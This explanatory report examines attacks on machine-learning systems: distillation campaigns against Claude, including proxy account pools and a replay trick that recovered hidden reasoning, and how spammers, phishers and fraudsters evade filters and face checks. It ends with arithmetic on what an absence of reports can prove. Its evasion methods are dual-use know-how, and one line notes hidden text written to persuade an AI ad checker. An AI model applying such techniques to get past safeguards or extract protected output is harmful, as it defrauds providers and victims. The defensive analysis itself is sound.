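Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic accused seven, with counts for five of them:

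| Company | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None given | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None given | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
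| Xiaomi | None given | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None given | |

The seventh company is SenseTime. The periods differ too much to rank the companies by speed, but MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the February total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 per cent.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September count is five times as high and covers a partly overlapping period. Either the campaign sped up sharply in the summer or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

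Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies go through proxy services, known there as "transfer stations", which run large pools of accounts. Some of these accounts use false identities or stolen cards and keys. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's pools, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

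Pooling also makes each account look less unusual. In the February campaigns, accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each in total, which a busy programmer could reach. Alibaba was less careful, sending nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak through some 3,500 accounts, or about one per account every 100 seconds, day and night.

The companies tried several ways of getting at Claude's reasoning:

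- In the campaign disclosed in February, DeepSeek asked Claude to look at a finished answer and write out the reasoning that might have led to it.
- Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before it answered.
- Moonshot and DeepSeek later used what Anthropic calls a cross-session replay attack. Claude's interface returns a coded reference in place of the full reasoning, so that later requests can refer back to it. The companies saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

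Some of the data came from other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect the same kind of material. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that it is hard to stop companies from buying logs of legitimate conversations. The buyer never contacts the provider, so there is no suspicious account to close.

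### How large is 151 million?

Published distillation datasets give a useful comparison. In 2023 a Stanford team trained the Alpaca model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to teach smaller models to reason. The same year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere improved an open-weight model's mathematics with only 1,000 questions and reasoning written by a Gemini model.

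An exchange is not the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text that it had already collected. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. Suppose that only one exchange in ten produced an example worth keeping:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Examples, at one in ten | Compared with Alpaca's 52,000 | Compared with R1's 800,000 |
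|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 15.1 million | 290 times | 19 times |
| MiniMax, February disclosure | 13 million | 1.3 million | 25 times | 1.6 times |
| DeepSeek, February disclosure | 150,000 | 15,000 | Less than a third | About a fiftieth |

The one-in-ten rate is a guess, but even if Alibaba had kept only one exchange in 150, it would have had more examples than the R1 set contains. DeepSeek's February total is much less remarkable, although 15,000 good examples of reasoning could still help a company that already had a strong model.

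The totals don't show how much the copying helped. A developer must first train a base model, and DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. If each of Alibaba's 151 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, they would equal about 1 per cent of that. But the last stages of training need far less data and have a large effect on how a model reasons and codes, so a small share of the text could account for a large share of the improvement. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were. The best evidence would come from comparing two versions of a model, one trained with Claude's answers and one without, but only the accused companies could do that.

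### What outsiders can check

Anthropic identified who was behind the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases information from other companies that had seen the same users. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published plans, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

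These methods are sensible, and a match with named employees would be strong evidence. But Anthropic published neither the request data nor the names, so readers have to trust its staff. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors and a political interest, since it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek in 2025. It did so again on 12 February 2026, in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives that alleged "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. Just Security reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes passages that describe Chinese companies moving from copying reasoning to longer processes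 that also generate and clean data. The quoted passages don't give the number of accounts or exchanges.

The US government made its own accusations in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks used to expose proprietary information, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus but neither Fable nor K3, so it doesn't support Kratsios's specific claim.

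The fullest official account is a joint advisory from September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining this data.

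Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after that. Anthropic released one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September 2025, after the stated period. The agencies may mean the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but then the list does not explain how the original R1 became so good. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled also include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These errors suggest that the agencies put the advisory together hastily, though they don't disprove the rest of it. The advisory may also not be independent confirmation, since much of its information probably came from the American companies.

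The Chinese government rejects the accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called them groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. The accused companies have said less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and Alibaba had not answered the *Global Times* in June. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime and called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

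DeepSeek's researchers had answered the earlier suspicion about OpenAI in their replies to the reviewers of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had probably been trained on AI-generated text from the web. Outsiders can't settle the matter by questioning a model, because one that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so either from answers its developer collected from ChatGPT or from the many that people have posted online.

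### Is this the academic attack?

Both kinds of attacker want the abilities of a model that somebody else paid to build, but their methods have little in common. Tramèr and colleagues tried to match the original's answers, including its mistakes, with as few queries as possible. A company that distils Claude wants a model that is good at coding, and has no reason to care whether the copy makes Claude's mistakes. It can send millions of queries, and it puts most of its ingenuity into hiding who is sending them.

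Defences against the academic attack therefore do little against distillation. A provider can hide the scores that Carlini and colleagues needed and customers will hardly notice, but it can't hide the answers they pay for. The replay of Claude's reasoning is closer to what security researchers study, because the companies found and exploited a flaw in a technical control, though even that required no gradients.

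### Breach of contract or attack?

Many people would say that distillation breaks a provider's terms of service but isn't an attack on its security, because the user asks questions and the model answers them as designed. Google writes that extraction does not typically threaten the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity" of AI services, the three things security teams are supposed to protect, and that the risk falls mainly on developers and service providers. Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over its use of pirated books.

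The double standard is a good reason to doubt that the American companies deserve much sympathy, but how distillation should be classified depends on how the answers were obtained. A Chinese company that pays full price for Claude through a foreign address has broken Anthropic's rules and little else. One that uses stolen cards or keys has also defrauded their owners, and one that replays coded references to recover hidden reasoning has extracted something the product's owner keeps private. Anthropic describes all of this as illicit distillation and does not say how many of the exchanges involved theft, so its totals can't be read as counts of security attacks.

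Ordinary users can also be harmed, though mostly by the company doing the copying. When Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude, it sent Anthropic the live passwords of several Chinese companies, which a customer had entered thinking he was using Kimi. DeepSeek did the same with a customer's credentials for a Russian government database.

The choice of label affects how providers respond. A company would normally close an account for breaching its terms, but the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies' warning signs include heavy use at all hours and new accounts that quickly reach their limits. An honest company that runs automated tests overnight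 could match both signs and get worse answers without knowing why.

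## How do fraudsters evade machine-learning filters and face checks?

Fraudsters mostly evade filters and face checks by making changes that anyone could see. They pad an email with innocent words, blur a logo, put a page behind a CAPTCHA, or replace a phone's camera feed with a video of somebody else. Spammers have made money by getting past automatic filters for more than two decades, so their methods form the longest record of real attacks on machine learning.

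### Good words

By the early 2000s many spam filters added up evidence from single words. A common type, the naive Bayes filter, gives an email roughly this score:

score = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | legitimate))

The sum runs over the words in the email, and P(*w* | spam) is how often the word *w* occurs in spam. The filter blocks emails that score above some limit. If "mortgage" is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, it adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score. A word that is five times as common in legitimate mail subtracts about 1.6, so two such words outweigh "mortgage".

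Spammers padded their messages with ordinary words to get past filters. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured how well this worked against two types of filter in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). An attacker who got no feedback could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, and one who could send test messages could do the same with 30.

This early research is closer to what criminals do than the later work on images, because Lowd and Meek started with a trick that spammers already used. It also shows that trial and error can find the same information as calculating a gradient. In a filter that adds up word scores, the gradient is just the list of those scores, so a spammer who tests words one at a time is measuring the same numbers.

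Fraudsters still use this trick, though the extra words are now often invisible. In January 2025 Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported a rise in what it calls hidden text salting during the second half of 2024. Senders put invisible characters between the letters of a brand's name, so that a filter searching for "Norton" did not find it. In one English email, hidden French words led Microsoft's filter to classify the message as French. Some hidden text is now written to persuade the filter itself, as on the scam page aimed at an AI ad checker.

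*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) examines 5,181 malicious emails that had passed every filter at five companies between January and October 2024. At least 270 had a long run of blank lines after the fraudulent request, followed by random text. The reader stops after the request, but the filter also processes what follows it.

### A hundred phishing pages

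The best-known evidence that attackers don't compute gradients comes from phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to collect passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved calculated inputs, so they asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe what is probably the same system, since the two papers share three authors. It works roughly like this:

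1. Deep-learning models compare the appearance of a web page with the real pages of well-known brands such as PayPal.
2. If the page is identical to a real one, the system treats it as genuine.
3. Otherwise, the system finds the brand that the page resembles most. If the models' confidence in the resemblance is high, it marks the page as phishing. If their confidence is low, it treats the page as an unrelated, harmless site.
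4. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts, whose decisions help to train later versions.

In July 2022 about 9,000 phishing pages landed in this middle band. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. From the remaining pages they took 100, and two researchers tried to work out what had confused the detector in each case. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

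| Apparent trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one trick. An attacker can blur a logo without access to a model, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that people have known these techniques for decades.

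The researchers based their conclusion on looking at the pages, which don't show how the attackers made them. On their conference poster they wrote that maybe real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". A phisher may have blurred a logo to evade a filter, for example, or it may be blurry because he enlarged a small picture.

A more serious problem is that all 9,000 pages in the sample had received middling scores. A page that fooled the detector completely would have scored low, and the system would have passed it without sending it to the analysts. An attacker who calculated his changes would be aiming for that low score, so his most successful pages would be missing from the sample. The two researchers also judged the pages by eye, so they would have missed changes too small to see.

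The sample also comes from one company, one month and one kind of detector, which looks only for imitations of known brands. Attackers would use different tricks against a filter that examines web addresses or page code. The study is strong evidence that crude changes can confuse a commercial deep-learning detector, but it gives little indication of how rare calculated changes are.

### Half a million more pages

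In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) used phishing addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023, rather than one company's queue. They ran 451,514 pages through six detectors that other researchers had published, tried a seventh on a smaller sample, and reviewed 1,000 pages that each of the six had missed.

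One of the six, Phishpedia, looks for a brand's logo on a page that doesn't belong to the brand. On 736 of the 1,000 pages it missed, a person could see what was different. The most common difference was an outdated logo (194 pages), followed by a changed logo background (157) and a missing logo (88). Outdated logos may not be deliberate, because phishers often reuse old templates.

The other 264 pages had logos that looked right. Ji and colleagues examined 206 of them more closely and found that 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and Phishpedia's threshold of 0.83. They suggest that attackers might be developing ways to keep a logo convincing while staying below the threshold. This is only weak evidence of deliberate evasion. The detector missed these pages because they scored below the threshold, and a slightly degraded copy of the right logo would naturally score close to it. An attacker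 could produce such a copy unintentionally by saving the picture at a lower quality.

Ji and colleagues also tested how much a phisher would gain by calculating. They altered the logos on pages from 110 brands, gave the pages lookalike web addresses, and recorded how many Phishpedia caught:

| Change to the logo | Pages caught |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Small change calculated with the Fast Gradient Sign Method | 59.8% |
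| Small change calculated in repeated gradient steps | 58.3% |
| Capital letters swapped for small ones, or the reverse | 35.6% |
| Blurring | 32.2% |
| Different colours | 17.9% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% |

Removing the logo worked far better than calculating a change to it. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the calculated changes had to be hard to see. But a phisher has no reason to make changes hard to see unless visible ones make his victims suspicious.

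People sometimes recognise phishing pages designed to evade filters. Yuan and colleagues showed 235 people a mixture of legitimate and evasive pages, including some of the hundred real evasive pages, and showed another 235 people ordinary phishing pages instead. Participants recognised the real evasive pages more often than the ordinary phishing pages, but they knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants what the study was about. They found that some evasive pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others.

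A phisher has to get past a filter and fool a person with the same attack, which researchers often forget. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a review of cases taken mostly from ATLAS, objects, among other things, that some supposedly real-world attacks would not achieve what a real attacker wants.

### Altered pictures

People who advertise pornography and sexual services on social media also have to get past image filters. In 2019 a team led by Kan Yuan published *Stealthy Porn*, a study of sexual images that advertisers had altered for this purpose. The team collected 4,042,690 images from popular social media sites. Customers still had to see what was on offer, so the team trained a model to focus on the parts of a picture where the sexual content was least disguised. Using it, they found more than 4,000 altered advertisements, about one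 image in a thousand.

The advertisers had added noise or texture, blurred or covered parts of the body, changed the colours, rotated the picture or laid another image over it. These changes evaded widely used detectors, including Google's commercial service and an open model from Yahoo, but were obvious to anyone looking at the picture. The total depends on a detector the team built, so it would not include pictures that this detector also missed.

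The emails that Boulila and colleagues collected contain the closest thing to the small, hard-to-see changes of academic research. On 167 phishing pages, linked to 103 messages, a short piece of code shifted every colour by 4 degrees around the colour wheel. A person would hardly notice, but software that compares colours with the genuine page might detect the change. The phishers applied the same shift to everything, so they did not need a separate calculation for each page. It is unknown whether they chose 4 degrees by testing.

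### Hiding the page from the filter

Many phishers try to hide the page from the filter rather than make the filter misjudge it. *Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation* (2022) describes pages that showed their real content only after the visitor solved a reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs. An automatic detector that couldn't solve it received a page with almost nothing to analyse.

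In the 2024 emails that Boulila and colleagues studied, 943 of the 1,267 messages meant to collect passwords (74 per cent) led to pages protected by Turnstile, a free Cloudflare service that website owners use to keep bots out. Google's reCAPTCHA also appeared in 314. Other pages asked for a one-time code that the phisher had sent in a separate message. For 151 messages, a script checked the visitor's email address against the phisher's list before it loaded the fake login page.

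Some phishers also exploited differences in how software reads QR codes. In 35 emails, they put extra characters before the web address inside the code. Phone cameras ignored them and offered to open the page, but two of three leading email security products failed to find the link in April 2024. Both vendors have since fixed this.

Phishers also prepared for filters that treat new websites as suspicious. They typically registered a web domain about 24 days before the email arrived, whereas an earlier study found that criminals sent their emails at about the time the site appeared.

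Boulila and colleagues' sample has nearly the opposite bias to the hundred phishing pages. It contains only emails that got past the filters and that an employee then recognised and reported. It can't show how often any of these tricks works, because it leaves out both the emails that fooled employees and those the filters blocked. At these companies, the filters blocked 17 per cent of more than 60 million incoming emails a month as malicious or spam.

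### Why guessing is enough

Attackers who have a model's parameters can compute its gradients, which reduce the number of attempts they need to evade it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found that the gradient was effective at identifying the places worth changing, so a much wider search helped little. But most criminals can easily make many attempts, and those who can test in private have little need for a model's parameters. Until Dutch and American authorities shut it down in May 2025, the website AVCheck let malware authors find out which antivirus products would detect their programs before they released them.

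A spammer also needs only one version to get through. If each version had a 2 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 would pass is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. In practice the versions are not independent, because a filter that recognises something they all share will block them all. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, has argued that the hard part of an attack is therefore building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing obvious in common, rather than calculating the change.

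Apruzzese and colleagues' other two case studies concern these costs. One describes Facebook's four-layer spam filter. The first layers stop attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, often without any machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few posts reach. The verdict is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer may not know what blocked him or whether a model was involved. This makes gradients nearly useless to him and testing harder. Apruzzese and colleagues say that only a small share of malicious activity gets through, and only with great effort. The study describes the defence and does not count the methods that spammers tried.

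The other concerns the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which Gao, Samtani and Ampel describe as an annual contest for studying how adversaries can evade machine-learning detectors. In the phishing part, contestants had to get pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages.

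Academic papers usually judge an attack by how many queries it needs, which would make the winners' method better. A criminal who counts his own time might prefer the method that took 608 queries. The contest was an exercise, though, and its entrants may differ from criminals in skill and patience. Of the three case studies, only the one on phishing pages examines what real attackers made.

### Fake faces

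A face check on a phone usually tests whether the face matches a photograph, such as the one on an identity card, and whether a live person is in front of the camera. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera a photograph or mask, or wears a disguise, like the man who wore wigs to claim California unemployment benefits. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds the software a prepared video.

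ATLAS lists an injection attack on the tax system in Shanghai that began in 2018. Two men bought people's personal details and high-resolution photographs of their faces on the black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces moved and blinked. They then used an app on modified phones to replace the camera's picture with the video. They used the accounts they opened this way to run a shell company that issued false tax invoices.

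MITRE writes that the men collected $77 million, but press reports of the prosecution gave a similar sum, about 500 million yuan, as the value of the invoices. Sellers of false invoices normally keep only a small part of the face value, so the men probably earned far less.

The face-matching model in Shanghai matched the face correctly, because the video showed the person whose account the men were opening. Only the test for a live person failed, so a better face-matching model would have made no difference.

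Fraudsters have since found easier ways to get the faces. In February 2024 the security company Group-IB described GoldPickaxe, a malicious phone app that posed as a government service in Thailand and asked users to record videos of themselves. Group-IB thought the fraudsters were using the recordings to make face-swapped videos and get into victims' bank accounts.

iProov, a British company that sells face checks, reported in 2025 that attacks using virtual cameras on phones had risen by 2,665 per cent in a year and face swaps by 300 per cent. The first figure means nearly 28 times as many attacks, but a very small starting number could produce the same percentage. Both figures cover only the attacks that iProov detected.

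Researchers have also calculated patterns that mislead face recognition. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues used gradients to design the colours of printed spectacle frames, and a face-recognition system identified one man who wore a pair as the actress Milla Jovovich. The researchers needed detailed knowledge of the model, and their attack solved a problem the Shanghai fraudsters didn't have. Developers also use gradients to train face-swapping software, but they train it to produce a convincing face. A fraudster can run it without knowing anything about the check he wants to pass.

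## How far can this evidence settle disputes about which attacks to defend against?

Published cases can prove that attackers use a method, but they can hardly ever prove that nobody does. One conviction for fooling a face check with a prepared video shows that fraudsters do this, but no single discovery could show that they never calculate a pattern like the one on the spectacle frames. How much we can conclude from not finding an attack therefore depends on how likely we would be to find it if it happened.

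### Attacks with no known criminal or government user

Three kinds of attack that researchers have studied for years have no publicly known case of criminal or government use:

- Gradient-optimised inputs. Artists use them through Glaze and Nightshade, but nobody has publicly caught a criminal or a spy doing so.
- Membership inference. The attacker sends the model somebody's record and looks at how confident the answer is, because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on.
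- Model inversion, which reconstructs training data from the model. Given a face-recognition model and a name, the attacker can start with a blank picture and keep adjusting it until the model is nearly certain that it shows that person. The result can resemble the real face.

Hidden triggers in the weights of widely used models, which also have no confirmed case, raise the same problem.

The claim that no case exists rests on a few searches. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A journalist reporting a fraud would seldom use either term, so these searches could easily have missed cases.

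Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris searched more widely in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, whose conference version appeared in October 2025. They started from ATLAS, added well-known work that claimed to be practical or "real-world", and found eight cases. They looked specifically for poisoning and for inversion by attackers with partial knowledge of the model, and found neither. But they use "inversion" for any attack that extracts the training data or the model, so they did not search for membership inference separately. They also left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the corruption of Tay.

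None of the 13 incidents that MITRE has added to ATLAS since 2023 matches any of the three kinds either. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Raff and colleagues took most of their cases from the same catalogue.

### Why there might be no reports

An attack can be missing from the public record because nobody uses it, nobody notices it, victims don't report it, or no target yet makes it worth the effort.

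Attackers often have an easier way to get what they want than fooling the model. Raff and colleagues discuss a much-cited scenario in which an attacker alters a medical scan so that a model misdiagnoses the patient. The attacker would have to get into the hospital's systems and change the scan unnoticed, and with that access could simply change the diagnosis in the patient's record. Similarly, malware authors can get past antivirus products without studying the detection model by buying packers, programs that disguise a file's contents.

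Some attacks would leave almost nothing to notice. A membership query, which tests whether a record was in the training data, looks like any other question, and the model works normally afterwards. How noticeable a gradient attack is depends more on where the attacker does the calculations. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) attacked a small image classifier 100 times with each of several methods. A method that used gradients needed about 7 queries on average to fool an ordinary model and about 21 to fool one trained to resist attacks. A search without gradients needed 63 for the ordinary model and 72 for the resistant one. Each query was nearly identical to the one before it, unlike ordinary customers' queries.

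They then added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50. On the resistant model, it caught 93 of 100 gradient attacks and 87 of 100 searches. It still caught 75 of the gradient attacks when the attacker sent 35 rounds of harmless pictures between attempts, although attackers who left longer gaps nearly always succeeded. A company that keeps its logs and compares queries therefore has a fair chance of noticing somebody who probes its live service, but not somebody who works out the attack on their own copy of the model and sends only the finished picture.

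Victims may also notice an attack and not disclose it. A company that found someone testing which patients were in its training data would gain little by announcing it, and might not consider it a breach. MITRE set up its private reporting scheme for such cases.

Finally, an attack may be rare because few good targets exist yet. Developers train chatbots largely on public web pages, so learning that a chatbot was trained on a particular page is worth little. A model trained on an HIV clinic's patient records would be a much better target, but few clinics let strangers query such a model. If many did, the attack could become profitable even if nobody improved it.

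Other kinds of evidence would help separate these explanations. Companies could search old logs for runs of nearly identical queries, researchers could interview security staff in confidence, and someone could count how many models trained on sensitive records accept queries from outsiders.

### What a year without reports can rule out

We can estimate how much an absence of reports tells us about whether an attack is happening if we guess how visible the attack would be.

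Suppose attackers use a method *k* times a year on average, and that each use has a probability *d* of being both detected and published. The expected number of published cases is *kd*. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance that a year passes with no published case is:

P(no report) = e^(−*kd*)

If an attack is used 20 times a year and each use has a 0.5 chance of being reported (*d* = 0.5), the chance of no reports that year is e^(−10), or about 0.00005, so at least one report is almost certain. If *d* is 0.02, the chance of no reports rises to e^(−0.4), or about 0.67.

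The same formula gives an upper limit on *k* after a silent year. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *k* at which silence would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−*kd*) equal to 0.05 gives *kd* = ln 20, which is about 3, so the limit is about 3/*d*:

| Chance that any one use is detected and published | Chance of a silent year if attackers use the method 20 times | 95% upper limit on uses after a silent year |
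|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 30 |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 150 |

The figure of 150 is an upper limit, not an estimate of how many attacks took place. The true number could be zero, which would also produce a year without reports.

A malicious release of a popular AI package is a visible attack, because thousands of people install it, the registry records every release, and several security companies routinely examine new packages. If somebody notices such a release 80 per cent of the time, investigators correctly identify it in 90 per cent of those cases, and they publish 70 per cent of what they identify, then *d* is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5. If a year had passed without a report, we could reasonably have concluded that such attacks were rare. But attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, and the public learned of both attacks within days.

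Membership inference against a hospital's model is an example of an invisible attack. Suppose the hospital notices something odd in 10 per cent of attacks, recognises 40 per cent of those as membership inference, and publishes half of the ones it recognises. Then *d* is 0.02. Someone who began the year thinking it equally likely that attackers did this 20 times a year or never should still give 20 times a year a 40 per cent chance after a year with no published reports. For the package attack, that chance would fall to about one in 22,000.

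Anyone can get the answer they want from this formula by choosing a suitable *d*, and few people have tried to measure *d*. A company could measure part of it by having its own testers attack a model without warning the security staff, then counting how many attacks the staff noticed. This test would not show how often companies publish the attacks they find.

The formula also assumes that every use has the same chance of detection. If ten of the 20 uses would be by clumsy attackers with a *d* of 0.5 and ten by a government that nobody ever detects, a silent year is good evidence that the clumsy attackers' uses did not happen, but no evidence about the government's. Ten silent years at *d* = 0.02 would lower the limit from 150 uses a year to 15, but only if attackers' habits and victims' vigilance had stayed the same for a decade, and many of the products are newer than that.

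The same arithmetic applies to shares of a sample, such as the hundred evasive phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues attributed none of them to a gradient calculation. The upper limit on the share of calculated pages is about 3 per cent if they would have recognised every one, and about 30 per cent if they would have recognised only one in ten. They concede that they could be certain about a page only by asking the attacker, and call this a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is impossible to provide. They still think attackers would choose the cheaper methods, which is a good argument, but it is based on economics rather than the sample.

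### How much do professional watchers see?

The chance of detection depends partly on how much security companies see of online crime, and each seems to see a small part of it. Many companies buy threat intelligence, which usually includes a feed of internet addresses, domains and file fingerprints that attackers have used. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors with each other and with four large free ones, and found almost no overlap.

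Overall, 13.0 per cent of one vendor's indicators appeared in the other's feed, and 1.3 per cent of the other's appeared in the first's, according to the paper's figures as quoted in an article on threat feeds by the Canadian network operator LARGnet. The second feed must therefore have been about ten times as large. Even for the 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, the slower vendor listed it about a month later on average.

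Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, put them back, and count how many in a second catch have marks. If the smaller feed were a fair sample of all malicious indicators, the larger vendor would be seeing about 13 per cent of the total, and the two together about 14 per cent. The real shares could be a good deal higher, because vendors have different customers in different countries, which reduces the overlap and makes the unseen part look bigger than it is. Attackers also change addresses so often that two vendors can watch the same campaign and record different ones.

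These are also counts of addresses and files, not of methods. Two vendors could agree that phishers blur logos while having hardly any phishing addresses in common. Low overlap is therefore a bigger problem for estimating how many attacks there were than for identifying what kinds there were. It also means that a genuine attack will often have only one source, so a lack of confirmation from a second vendor is weak evidence that the attack wasn't genuine.

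Other studies of feeds reach similar conclusions. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) measured a wide range of public and commercial feeds and found significant limitations in using them for their stated purposes. According to *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), that study found that most feeds had no indicators in common and that many indicators were false alarms. *TIBlender* (2026) presents a system that collects warnings of attacks from social media. Over 31 days the system flagged 4,914 domains and addresses as phishing, of which PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, contained 227. The paper points out that absence from a list doesn't show that a site is malicious. Some of the other 95 per cent may be phishing sites that PhishTank missed, and others may be the system's mistakes.

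If two threat feeds share only 4 per cent of their indicators, nearly everything in the second is new to a customer who already has the first, though some of it may be useless. Bouwman's figures therefore suggest that paid feeds add a lot to what defenders can get from public sources. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) concludes from the same figures that paid feeds probably add little, but the study did not buy any of the expensive feeds, so it could not check. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), on whether analysts can recognise hacking groups by their behaviour, describes the choice more fairly, as one between public reports that may be a biased selection and commercial feeds that often contain only one provider's view.

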